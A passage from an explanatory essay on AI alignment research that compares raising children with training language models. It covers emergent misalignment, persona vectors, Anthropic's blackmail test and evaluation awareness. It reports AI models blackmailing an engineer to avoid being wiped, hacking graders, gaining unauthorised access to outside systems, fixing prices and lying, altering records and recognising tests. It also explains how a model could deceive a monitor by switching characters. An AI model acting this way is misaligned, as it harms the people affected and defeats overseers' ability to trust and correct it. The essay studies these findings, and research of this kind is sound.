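If Anyone Builds It also argues that even people are less malleable than reformers hope, citing the Soviet Union's failure to produce a selfless "New Soviet Man". This is weak evidence about upbringing, because Soviet citizens lived with shortages and fear, which gave them good reasons to look after themselves first. But if human nature does resist re-education, that supports Byrnes's view that drives matter more than lessons.

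### People as the one working example

The AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope drew a more hopeful conclusion from human nature in 2022. Theorists had been asking, for example, how to make an idealised computer program want as many diamonds as possible. Turner and Pope pointed out that some people do want diamonds, and that many care about their dogs or about strangers. Some real process must have given people those values, so researchers can study it, whereas the theorists' problem may have no solution.

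The process also seems to need less precise instructions than one might expect. The brain's innate rewards respond to crude signals such as sweetness, and genes don't contain a description of any particular child. Yet most parents come to love their own particular children, and would refuse endless pleasure if getting it meant killing one of them.

Critics replied that people mostly get on with others of roughly equal power but treat animals, which are much weaker, badly. An AI far more powerful than people might treat us the same way. Turner and Pope answer that some people do care about animals, and that researchers should find out how those people differ from the rest. They compare this to flight. No bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep a bird in the air also work for a cargo plane.

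*A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, by the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, is also about care between unequals. Theories of morality as a bargain explain why equals cooperate, but not why a father looks after a baby who can offer nothing in return. Gopnik argues that a carer's own interests expand to include the child's. She also thinks that parents, teachers and grandparents have always faced the alignment problem, because they have to pass on their values to someone who will one day be free to reject them, and that AI researchers should therefore study how they do it.

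Her evidence is human child-rearing and a novella by Ted Chiang about people who bring up software creatures. She compares people to parents and the AI to their child. If the AI becomes more powerful than people, our safety will depend on whether the child looks after its parents. Parents' devotion to their babies is little evidence about whether it would.

Turner and Pope are right that the explanation must exist, but it may not be comforting, because the same learning process that produces vegetarians and devoted parents also produces swindlers, sometimes in the same family. Turner admits that he can explain only parts of how childhood rewards turn into adult values. The argument is a good reason to study people, but it doesn't show that the results will be reliable enough to build on.

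### Parenting that hands over control

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) goes further and proposes treating advanced AI somewhat like a growing child. Under its "autonomy-supporting parenting," developers would start with strong guidance and gradually let the AI make more decisions, beginning in limited areas. They would rely on dialogue more than control, with the aim that the AI holds its values as its own. They would also give the AI's preferences some weight in its training, negotiate its written principles with it, and discuss a shutdown with it instead of just announcing one.

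Most safety plans do the opposite and tighten control as AI becomes more capable. Mossakowski and Grass expect that to end in rebellion. They argue by analogy from Freud's theory of the mind, ideas about parenting, and game theory. Their practical material includes correspondence with an AI agent called Cade, which emailed them after they released an early version of the paper. None of this tests the method, but they make testable predictions. They expect an AI raised this way to be more stable, deceive people less, and make better decisions in situations its training did not cover.

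The proposal has the same weakness as testing emulations before their release, because an AI that wanted freedom for bad reasons would cooperate until it had enough freedom. Parents take a similar risk with teenagers, but a teenager is only one person and already has human drives. Mossakowski and Grass acknowledge that much of a child's structure is innate, and suggest that an AI's design and its early training on human text play a somewhat similar role. If that suggestion is wrong, Yudkowsky's objection applies to their plan as well.

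### Sympathy and approval

If drives matter this much, AI developers need to know which ones to build. In 2025 Byrnes described two that he thinks account for most human kindness. **Sympathy Reward** makes it pleasant to see other people happy and unpleasant to see them suffer. **Approval Reward** makes it pleasant when people, especially those we admire, think well of us.

Approval can influence people even when nobody else is there. A man tempted to lie may imagine what a friend, Jesus, or a cartoon hero from his childhood would think of him. Over time he comes to take pride in being honest, and may stay honest even when everyone around him would prefer the lie. Byrnes argues that this pride is different from a plan to become popular. The man can't gain anything by manipulating an imaginary hero into liking him.

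Sympathy or a desire for approval could be disastrous as the only social drive in a very powerful AI. An AI with only sympathy might put everybody on a heroin drip because that would produce the most pleasure. An AI that wanted only approval might flatter people, or alter their brains so that they adored it. Byrnes hopes that a mixture would be safer, because pride in respecting other people's wishes would restrain sympathy. He would leave out the human drives behind spite. He thinks these are at least partly separate from compassion, but he expects removing them to have side effects.

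Much of the design is still missing, including the code that would connect these drives to what the AI knows. A learning system stores its knowledge as unlabelled patterns, and designers would have to find the one that means "she is upset" before they could attach a reward to it. Evolution seems to have solved this partly with innate detectors for faces, voices, touch and ways of moving. But those detectors make mistakes. People feel sorry for teddy bears and can feel nothing for an enemy. An AI with similar detectors might try to comfort toys or ignore some people's suffering.

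Nobody knows how strong each drive should be. An AI with very strong sympathy would pursue pleasure regardless of the consequences, while one with very weak sympathy would hardly care about anyone. Byrnes reasons that some strength in between must work better, but he can't say which. He also sees no good answer to whether an AI's values should stay open to change. If they do, nobody can predict what it will want after a century of new technology and ideas. If its makers fix them in advance, it can't improve morally, and its values may make no sense in a changed world.

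The most important gap concerns power. Byrnes notices that when he is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures himself being caught. An AI certain it would never be caught might lack that restraint. But he is also careful about the truth when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, which suggests that pride is part of his motive. His example of a powerful man who stayed fairly sane is Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about thirty years. One politician is weak evidence compared with the experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, in which power over other people's pay had a corrupting effect even on people who scored as honest.

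Byrnes's current favourite plan is to build an AI with an innate dislike of confusion, which it would come to experience as pride in working out the truth and telling people, even when they don't want to hear it. He expects the plan to fail, but thinks the others he has considered are worse. His evidence comes from neuroscience, everyday life and his own feelings, and he presents the plan as a starting point.

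### Counting what people reward

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a more exact account of how experience could shape an AI's conduct. Its model leaves out feelings. An agent has a task to complete and a rule to follow, and in some situations it can't do both. For example, an assistant may receive an urgent request for a confidential document. It can send the document, which completes the task, or withhold it, which follows the rule. People then reward one action or the other.

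The agent keeps two counts for each kind of situation: how often it has arisen, and how often people rewarded the task. It begins with a uniform prior, which has the same effect as having already seen one judgement for each side. It then breaks the rule with this probability:

(1 + judgements for the task) / (2 + all judgements)

Suppose people have judged 100 such requests and favoured sending the document in five. The agent then trains in a sandbox where an automatic scorer checks only whether it has completed the task. Every exposure there counts as a judgement in favour of the task.

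| Experience so far | Calculation | Chance of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 50% |
| 100 human judgements, 5 for the task | 6/102 | 5.9% |
| The same, then 10 sandbox exposures | 16/112 | 14.3% |
| The same, then 90 sandbox exposures | 96/192 | 50% |

The agent needs 90 exposures in the sandbox to return to even odds because people had favoured the rule 95 times and the task five times, a lead of 90. If they had favoured the rule all 100 times, it would need 100 exposures. In this model, how long good conduct lasts is proportional to the amount of experience supporting it.

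The first lapse comes much sooner. After 100 judgements that all favour the rule, an agent in the sandbox is more likely than not to break it within 12 exposures. After 1,000 such judgements, that figure rises only to 37, because the delay grows roughly with the square root of the number of judgements. Running many copies makes an early lapse even more likely. After 100 judgements for the rule, each copy has about a 1% chance of breaking it at the first exposure, so the chance that at least one of 100 copies does so is 63%.

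### Why the agent doesn't always keep the rule

Because of how Brennan and colleagues model selection, an agent breaks a rule 6% of the time even when 95% of judgements support the rule. In their model, a developer runs many copies of an agent, keeps and multiplies those that took the rewarded action, and deletes the rest. All the copies in a given round face the same judgement, so if they all act alike, the developer deletes them all the first time a judgement goes against them.

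Suppose the judgement favours the task in eight rounds out of ten and the rule in two. A family of copies that always splits 80 to 20 between the task and the rule will end up almost seven times as large as one that splits evenly, and about four times as large as one that splits 95 to 5. The family does best by matching its behaviour to how often people reward each action, even though a single copy would earn more rewards by always choosing the task.

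This result depends on the shared judgement and the harsh penalty. If each copy served a different customer who judged it separately, the best policy would be to take whichever action people reward more often, so the agent in the example would never send the document. The same policy would be best if a copy that wrongly refused a task lost only half its offspring. An agent that knew this would keep the rule without exception until about 90 sandbox exposures had made it seem that people reward doing the task more often than not. The early lapses therefore come from one kind of selection, which may or may not resemble how companies choose between AI systems.

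Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that gives the task and the rule fixed weights, much like the man who found the wallet. With a weight of 0.3 on the owner's losses, he handed in £50, but he would keep a wallet holding £500, even if losing it cost the owner £650. Any agent that gives the task some fixed weight will likewise break the rule if the task is worth enough. The task's value doesn't affect the counting agent's choice, because that agent responds only to how often people reward the task. But in a new kind of situation, it has no counts to use and breaks the rule half the time.

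### Forgetting and forbidding

Brennan and colleagues compare the counting agent, which remembers everything it has seen, with one that forgets, moving a tenth of the way towards each new judgement. Seven sandbox exposures are enough to make the forgetting agent break the rule at least half the time, however long people have trained it. Its good conduct lasts only as long as it keeps returning to people who reward it. The effects of some human programmes seem to fade in the same way once daily life stops rewarding what they taught. Forgetting also helps the agent keep up when people's standards change.

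A designer could instead forbid the action outright. In a situation where people never want the rule broken, the counting agent would break it an average of 4.5 times over 139 encounters. Starting the agent with 10,000 imaginary judgements in favour of the rule would lower that average to 0.014. A fixed prohibition would lower it to zero, and no amount of sandbox training could undo the prohibition.

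The prohibition fails if the designer is wrong about what people want. If they want the document sent 5% of the time, every copy refuses on the first such occasion, after 20 encounters on average, and the whole family dies out. This again reflects the model's harsh penalty, since a real company would be unlikely to scrap an assistant for one refusal. Brennan and colleagues' advice is still sensible. They would forbid an action only where the designer can be sure that people never want it, and let the agent learn the rest. The choice is harder if one violation would end the whole deployment, because even a very cautious learner would then run that risk at each encounter.

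Brennan and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the model. Its agent can't flatter, deceive or tamper with its judges, which is the behaviour safety researchers fear most. The agent always recognises which kind of situation it is in and sees the judgement correctly, and it can't ask for advice instead of choosing. It also learns whatever its environment rewards, so bad judges would teach it bad conduct just as effectively.

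### Small neural networks

A real AI is a neural network and doesn't keep neat counts, so Brennan and colleagues tested whether small networks would behave like the agents in the model. They trained each network for 20,000 rounds, or about 139 exposures to each of 144 kinds of situation. In 60 of those kinds, people never rewarded the task. Each network then spent 3,000 rounds in a sandbox, which added about 21 exposures to each kind.

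Memory made the largest difference to networks that learned to predict people's judgements. Those that kept training on all their past examples broke the rule about 12% of the time after the sandbox, close to the counting agent's 13%. Those that learned only from the newest example broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four exposures per situation.

A developer can store every human judgement and mix it into an AI's later training. This may be an advantage over raising people, who can't repeatedly relive their whole childhood. But stored experience also preserves bad lessons. When the sandbox came first, with only 14 exposures to each situation, the networks with full memory still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds of human judgements.

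Other networks learned to repeat whichever of their own actions had earned a reward. With full memory, they kept the rule almost perfectly, even through the sandbox. But that record was a poor guide to how they would behave when the temptation grew. When Brennan and colleagues tested them on tasks worth twice as much as any in training, they broke the rule 69% of the time, compared with 9% for the networks that had learned to predict judgements.

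These networks had only two layers of 32 units each, and how far the results apply to larger systems is uncertain. Brennan and colleagues have designed a similar experiment for a language model, in which human judgements and task-only training would alternate in both orders, but they have not yet reported running it.

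## Training the character of language models

Nobody has built a brain emulation or a brain-like AI, but companies have been training the character of language models for several years. They can save a model, train copies of it in different ways and compare the results, which nobody can do with a child or a prisoner. Their experiments are therefore the most direct evidence on how trustworthy people can make a human-like AI.

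### One character among many

A model that learns to predict text has to learn a lot about people. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks David, a former coworker, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. A good prediction of what comes next depends on what David wants and how far he will go to get it. After training on huge numbers of stories, speeches and arguments, a model can continue the words of many characters, including villains and fictional robots.

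Marks and colleagues' persona selection model also offers a way to predict what later training will do. One asks what sort of character would give each reply that developers train the model to give. Training on that reply should make the Assistant more like that character in other ways too.

Some odd results fit this prediction. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example saying that the United States has 38 states. Another model learned from documents that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When users told it to be Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

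Assistants also behave like people in ways that nobody is likely to have trained them to. For example, a Claude model running a vending-machine business promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Researchers have found further support inside the models, where the pattern of activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters already exists before post-training and, at that stage, represents helpful, professional people.

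Some mistakes look much less human, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues reply that a character in a novel may get the boiling point of water wrong because the author doesn't know it. That is reasonable, but it makes their account harder to refute, because almost any inhuman behaviour could be explained as the model portraying its character badly.

### From insecure code to general malice

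In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment in which they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples where a user asked for ordinary code and the reply contained a security flaw, with no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

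On the persona account, each flawed program is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose a model initially assigns a 1% chance to the Assistant being malicious. Suppose also that a malicious programmer would put a flaw in half of his programs, and a well-meaning one would do so by mistake in 5%. One flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, which raises the chance from 1% to about 9%. A second raises it to about 50%, and a third to about 91%.

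Real training departs from this arithmetic, which implies that a few dozen examples would make malice almost certain. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that was 90% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers only 43% of the time, even when the prompt resembled its training data. Marks and colleagues also think it is somewhat too strong to treat training as only an update of probabilities.

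Researchers have found likely traces of the bad character inside the models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-4o for the pattern of activity that most influenced the effect. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. The pattern was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the model's original training text, so they named it the "toxic persona".

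In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four openly available models. Adjusting one pattern at a time made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these patterns, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

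*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that training on insecure code wears away a model's earlier safety training. This can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues also found it in models that had never had safety training, but it may explain part of it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other patterns weaken in misaligned models, and that strengthening some of these again makes the models behave better. Training on insecure code therefore probably both strengthens a bad character and weakens a good one.

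Training a model on insecure code may also make it worse at playing any character. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models answered the same questions repeatedly in the same role. Training on insecure code reduced the consistency of their answers by 75% on average, but secure code reduced it by 60%, so most of the drop came from retraining of any kind. Large swings in ratings were much more specific to insecure code. In GPT-4o, 109 of 3,000 combinations of role and question varied by at least four points on the rating scale after training on insecure code, compared with two after secure code.

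In trials with people, what is learned usually doesn't carry over to other situations. A child who learns to share in a training session may not share anywhere else, and Hartshorne and May found that cheating in one situation barely predicted cheating in another. In language models, by contrast, training on code can change how a model responds to questions about medicine and politics. This is alarming when the training teaches bad behavior, but good behavior might spread as widely.

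The spread also seems to follow a regular pattern. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared how often models showed a trained trait inside and outside the area of training. They converted each rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Plotted against each other, the converted rates fell roughly on a single straight line for models of different families and sizes.

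Suppose the line has a slope of 1 and passes through −2 when the rate in training is 50%. A model that misbehaves in 50% of its coding answers will misbehave in about 2% of its other answers, and one that misbehaves in 84% of its coding answers will misbehave in about 16% of the others. Training more gently mostly moved models down the line, so they showed less of the trained behaviour both inside and outside the area of training. Retraining only the later layers of the network made the line flatter for unsafe behaviour, which kept more of it inside the area of training. Human psychology has no comparable formula for how far a lesson will spread.

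### When the user asks for the bad code

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same flawed programs, but changed the user's request to ask for the flaw for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. These models did not become broadly malicious in the original tests. In the worked example, a well-meaning programmer and a malicious one would both supply the flaw on request, so the odds of malice are multiplied by 1 and do not change. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

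Developers now use the idea deliberately and call it inoculation prompting. If they expect some training examples to reward bad behaviour, they add an instruction that requests it, then remove the instruction when they deploy the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the bad behaviour then rarely appears by default but is fairly easy to bring back. For example, telling a model that it writes *secure* code brought back some of it.

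Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in several methods. GPT-4.1 trained on examples in which the flaws were requested gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip.

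Later training on good examples also hid the problem without fully removing it. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and honest conversations, GPT-4o looked normal in the standard tests. When the prompt asked for answers in the format of a computer program, 0.41% of the answers were still misaligned. That is a large improvement, but a developer who ran only the standard tests would have thought the misalignment was gone. So although traits spread more widely in models than in people, a model's conduct can still depend on the situation, including details as trivial as a mention of fish.

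The effect of asking for the code resembles labelling, in which adults treat a boy as a future criminal and he comes to see himself as one. In both cases, the effect depends on what the act seems to reveal about whoever did it. But the analogy is limited, because a label works partly through how other people treat the boy, which has no counterpart in training. Training also changes the model's network directly, whereas the boy might reject the label. The human effect is much smaller too, and we wouldn't expect careless work to give a programmer Nazi views. Marks and colleagues' school play comparison appeals to common sense, so it illustrates the persona account without adding evidence for it.

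### Adjusting a trait directly

If traits correspond to patterns of activity inside a model, developers can try to change the traits without examples or arguments. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to find such a pattern. Researchers prompt a model to behave evilly and then not to, and subtract its average activity in the second case from its average activity in the first. The difference is the "evil" vector. Adding this vector to the model's activity makes the model talk about unethical acts, and the vector's strength just before a reply helps predict how evil the reply will be.

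Subtracting the vector after bad training reversed the change in character but made the model less capable. Adding the vector during the bad training and removing it afterwards worked better. Because the vector already supplied the bad trait, the training did less to build it into the network. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. The method caused little loss of ability. Researchers could also use the vectors to find harmful training examples that another AI had read and missed. However, the experiments used two small models and mostly tested flattery, invented facts and crude displays of evil. A clever model's plan to deceive its developers might be much harder to detect.

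*Open Character Training* (2025) tested how firmly a trained character holds. It began a conversation with an out-of-character reply from the original model, then asked the newly trained model to continue. Models that had also trained on their own written reflections about their character returned to it more reliably than models that had only imitated good examples. This is encouraging, but one out-of-character reply is a milder test than a determined user or a long task.

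### Teaching Claude why

The best-known success in character training concerns blackmail. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic uses as a test, an AI that handles a company's email learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in any run.

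In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first looked for the cause of the misconduct. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, while the test gave the AI tools and let it act alone. They think the model treated the unfamiliar situation as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour specifically to the character of Claude.

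The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Refusing similar temptations | About 30 million | 15% |
| Refusing, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
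| More refusals with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The first set contained about 10,000 cases in which the AI did the right thing in a situation much like the test. Training on these helped surprisingly little. In many of the replies, the AI simply did its work and ignored the temptation. To produce better replies, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions about honesty, openness and respect for rules, then deleted the instructions before training. In the new replies, the AI made the same refusals but also discussed its ethical obligations.

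In the advice set, the user faces the dilemma, and the AI has no chance to do wrong. For example, a security engineer at a power company asks whether automatic defences should be able to cut off more of the network without human approval. The AI explains the risks on both sides, suggests faster ways to get approval, and leaves the people responsible to set the limit. This set worked as well as the largest set of refusals, with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on it also did best in a broader assessment of misconduct.

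The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Another copy of Claude had rewritten each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewriting, misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. But rewriting improves many things, so the result doesn't show that the reasons alone made the difference.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, more directly tested the effect of giving models reasons. They trained models on documents about five rules, and added either explanations of the rules or an equal length of more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In one model, the rate of this behavior fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with more detailed rules. In a second model, it fell from 6% to zero with explanations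 and to 2% with more detailed rules.

This reverses much of what researchers found in people. Ethics classes reduce students' meat purchases a little at best, and ethics professors behave about as well as their colleagues. One possible reason is that a student who accepts the argument against eating meat still likes the taste. If Kutasov and colleagues are right about the dramatic story, the model had no comparable desire to blackmail anyone, and the training only had to change which story it continued. Teaching a model reasons might do much less to reduce misconduct that other training has rewarded. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded it.

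They also tried to change the model's expectations about AI before it was trained on conversations. They wrote documents that discussed the constitution, as well as fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Human role models may work in a similar way, but no trial has controlled which stories children hear before they learn to speak.

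Training a model on situations like those in a test is risky because it hides the model's faults without correcting them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on staged temptations and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that such training did not improve conduct in their broader assessment. Schools and prisons can make the same mistake when they judge a course by a questionnaire that resembles its lessons.

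### Recognising the test

A rival explanation for these successes is that the models have learned to recognise a test. *Demand characteristics* compares this to a familiar problem in psychology, where volunteers guess an experiment's purpose and behave accordingly. A model's training text includes descriptions of safety tests, and a scenario in which an email reveals an affair just before a shutdown is easy to recognise as one.

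*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* discusses an experiment that provides some direct evidence for this explanation. Researchers looked for patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had grown stronger during alignment training, and found that several of them represented fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model behaved more like Claude Sonnet 4, its worse-behaved predecessor. At least some of the improvement therefore seems to have depended on the model detecting that the situation was not real.

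Other evidence suggests that recognition is not the full explanation. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose pre-training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so the models could not have read about it. The advice set contained no staged temptations that could have taught a model what a trap looks like. But a model can suspect a trap it has never seen before. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* notes that Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5, even though only Sonnet 4.5 was trained on staged temptations.

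Recognition of the test and better character may both explain the perfect score, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed. A prisoner's good behavior before a parole hearing is hard to interpret for the same reason, but researchers can look inside a model for suspicion that it is being tested and suppress some of it.

### Whether the changes survive

Some of the gains lasted through further training. Kutasov and colleagues took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on the constitution documents, and gave them all reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better at the end. But this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result doesn't show whether the gains would last through training that didn't.

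OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a harder test. One model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training. The documents had the expected effect on the models' answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. In more realistic conversations, the first two models mostly scored about the same, and neither did worse than the third. The models did not differ significantly when they had to carry out tasks.

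Stories of bad AIs improved models' behavior in conversation as much as stories of good ones did, which is hard to explain if models simply copy the characters they read about. OpenAI suggests that both sets of stories may have drawn the models' attention to alignment or made them better at noticing when they were being tested. Unlike Anthropic's documents, OpenAI's did not discuss a detailed constitution, and OpenAI did not follow them with conversations that put the lessons into practice.

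That second difference may be important. Li and colleagues found that training on documents and then on good examples reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another, far more than either did alone. They also showed that documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. They trained two models on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie. One model had already been trained on documents that attributed this preference to affordability, and it went on to prefer cheaper art and transport. The other model's documents attributed it to a liking for American things, and that model became more pro-American in its political opinions. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026), in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, tried similar methods on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and found that training on conversations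 instilled good traits that held in unfamiliar situations.

The advantage of training on documents can disappear with enough other training. Li and colleagues gave one model up to 80,000 examples of good behaviour with written reasoning, after which it did about as well whether or not it had also been trained on the documents. This fading is reassuring because the model trained without the documents caught up, much as untreated children can catch up with treated ones.

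Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a small number of contrary examples can largely override a principle a model has been taught. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice. When the principles later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed to favour the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

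The two versions were almost indistinguishable in conversation. Both knew the charter, and both said about equally often that they preferred rules to profit. The second version also became less likely to follow the charter as the fair crew became more expensive. After reinforcement learning, another model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and chose the profitable crew anyway. Language models can therefore show the gap between moral opinions and conduct that is common in people.

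In Brennan and colleagues' model of socialisation, good conduct lasts in proportion to the experience behind it, so conduct learned from such a large body of text might have been expected to withstand 164 examples. Descriptions of good behaviour may have much less effect than practice. Baines and colleagues found some support for this when they gave examples of only five of the charter's seven rules. The documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another, but the gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone follow them.

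These experiments used an artificial task and usually one training run per condition, and AI companies may have better methods. But the contradictory examples made up only 2% of the set, and a company that trains a model on millions of tasks could easily reward the wrong behaviour that often by accident.

### Misconduct beyond the blackmail test

A perfect score on the blackmail test doesn't mean a model behaves well elsewhere. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to cut costs. The instruction may have encouraged this, but a trustworthy manager with the same instruction would still refuse to fix prices.

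Training can also reward misconduct. In one of OpenAI's training runs, models hacked the grading system to get higher scores, and researchers caught them partly because they wrote "let's hack" in their reasoning. A model that left its plan out of its reasoning would have been harder to catch.

Some misconduct has affected real organisations. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which it gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The rate was about one incident per 47,000 records, though the search may have missed some. A set of records that the search overlooked contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By then, Anthropic had adopted its new methods for the models it released.

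A person who did something seriously wrong once in 47,000 tasks might never do so in a career. At the same rate, an AI that carried out a million such tasks would do it about 21 times. Because all copies of a model share its faults, replacing one copy with another would not help.

New kinds of misconduct also appear as developers deal with the old ones. After blackmail had largely stopped, Anthropic placed AI agents in a wide range of simulated jobs and found some that altered records, hid a change to a program or deliberately mislabelled a transcript. These acts resemble ordinary office fraud, and a supervisor could overlook them more easily than blackmail.

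### Is the character in control?

Training the character is enough to make a model trustworthy only if the character drives the model's behaviour, which Marks and colleagues leave open. At one extreme, the model is like an alien actor that has its own aims and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own, so a trustworthy Assistant would make the whole system trustworthy.

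In one experiment, researchers wrote a message from a user who would ask for help with a dice problem if a coin came up heads, and with poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before post-training, it had typically given the two results about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had affected words that were supposed to be the user's. This could mean that the model itself has acquired preferences, or only that the Assistant's traits affect everything it writes.

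The answer may also change if models are trained with more reinforcement learning. This training can produce skilled behaviour without any human example, as it did in programs that taught themselves chess, so increasing it gives a model more opportunity to develop aims that don't belong to any character. Marks and colleagues saw no sign that their account predicted behaviour less well in 2025, when companies greatly increased this kind of training, but they think the account could become much less useful.

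A language model might deceive people even if none of the characters it plays is deceitful. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows of nothing that happened after 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Games. Bob's denial would be sincere, so a monitor that checked the character for signs of lying would miss the deception.
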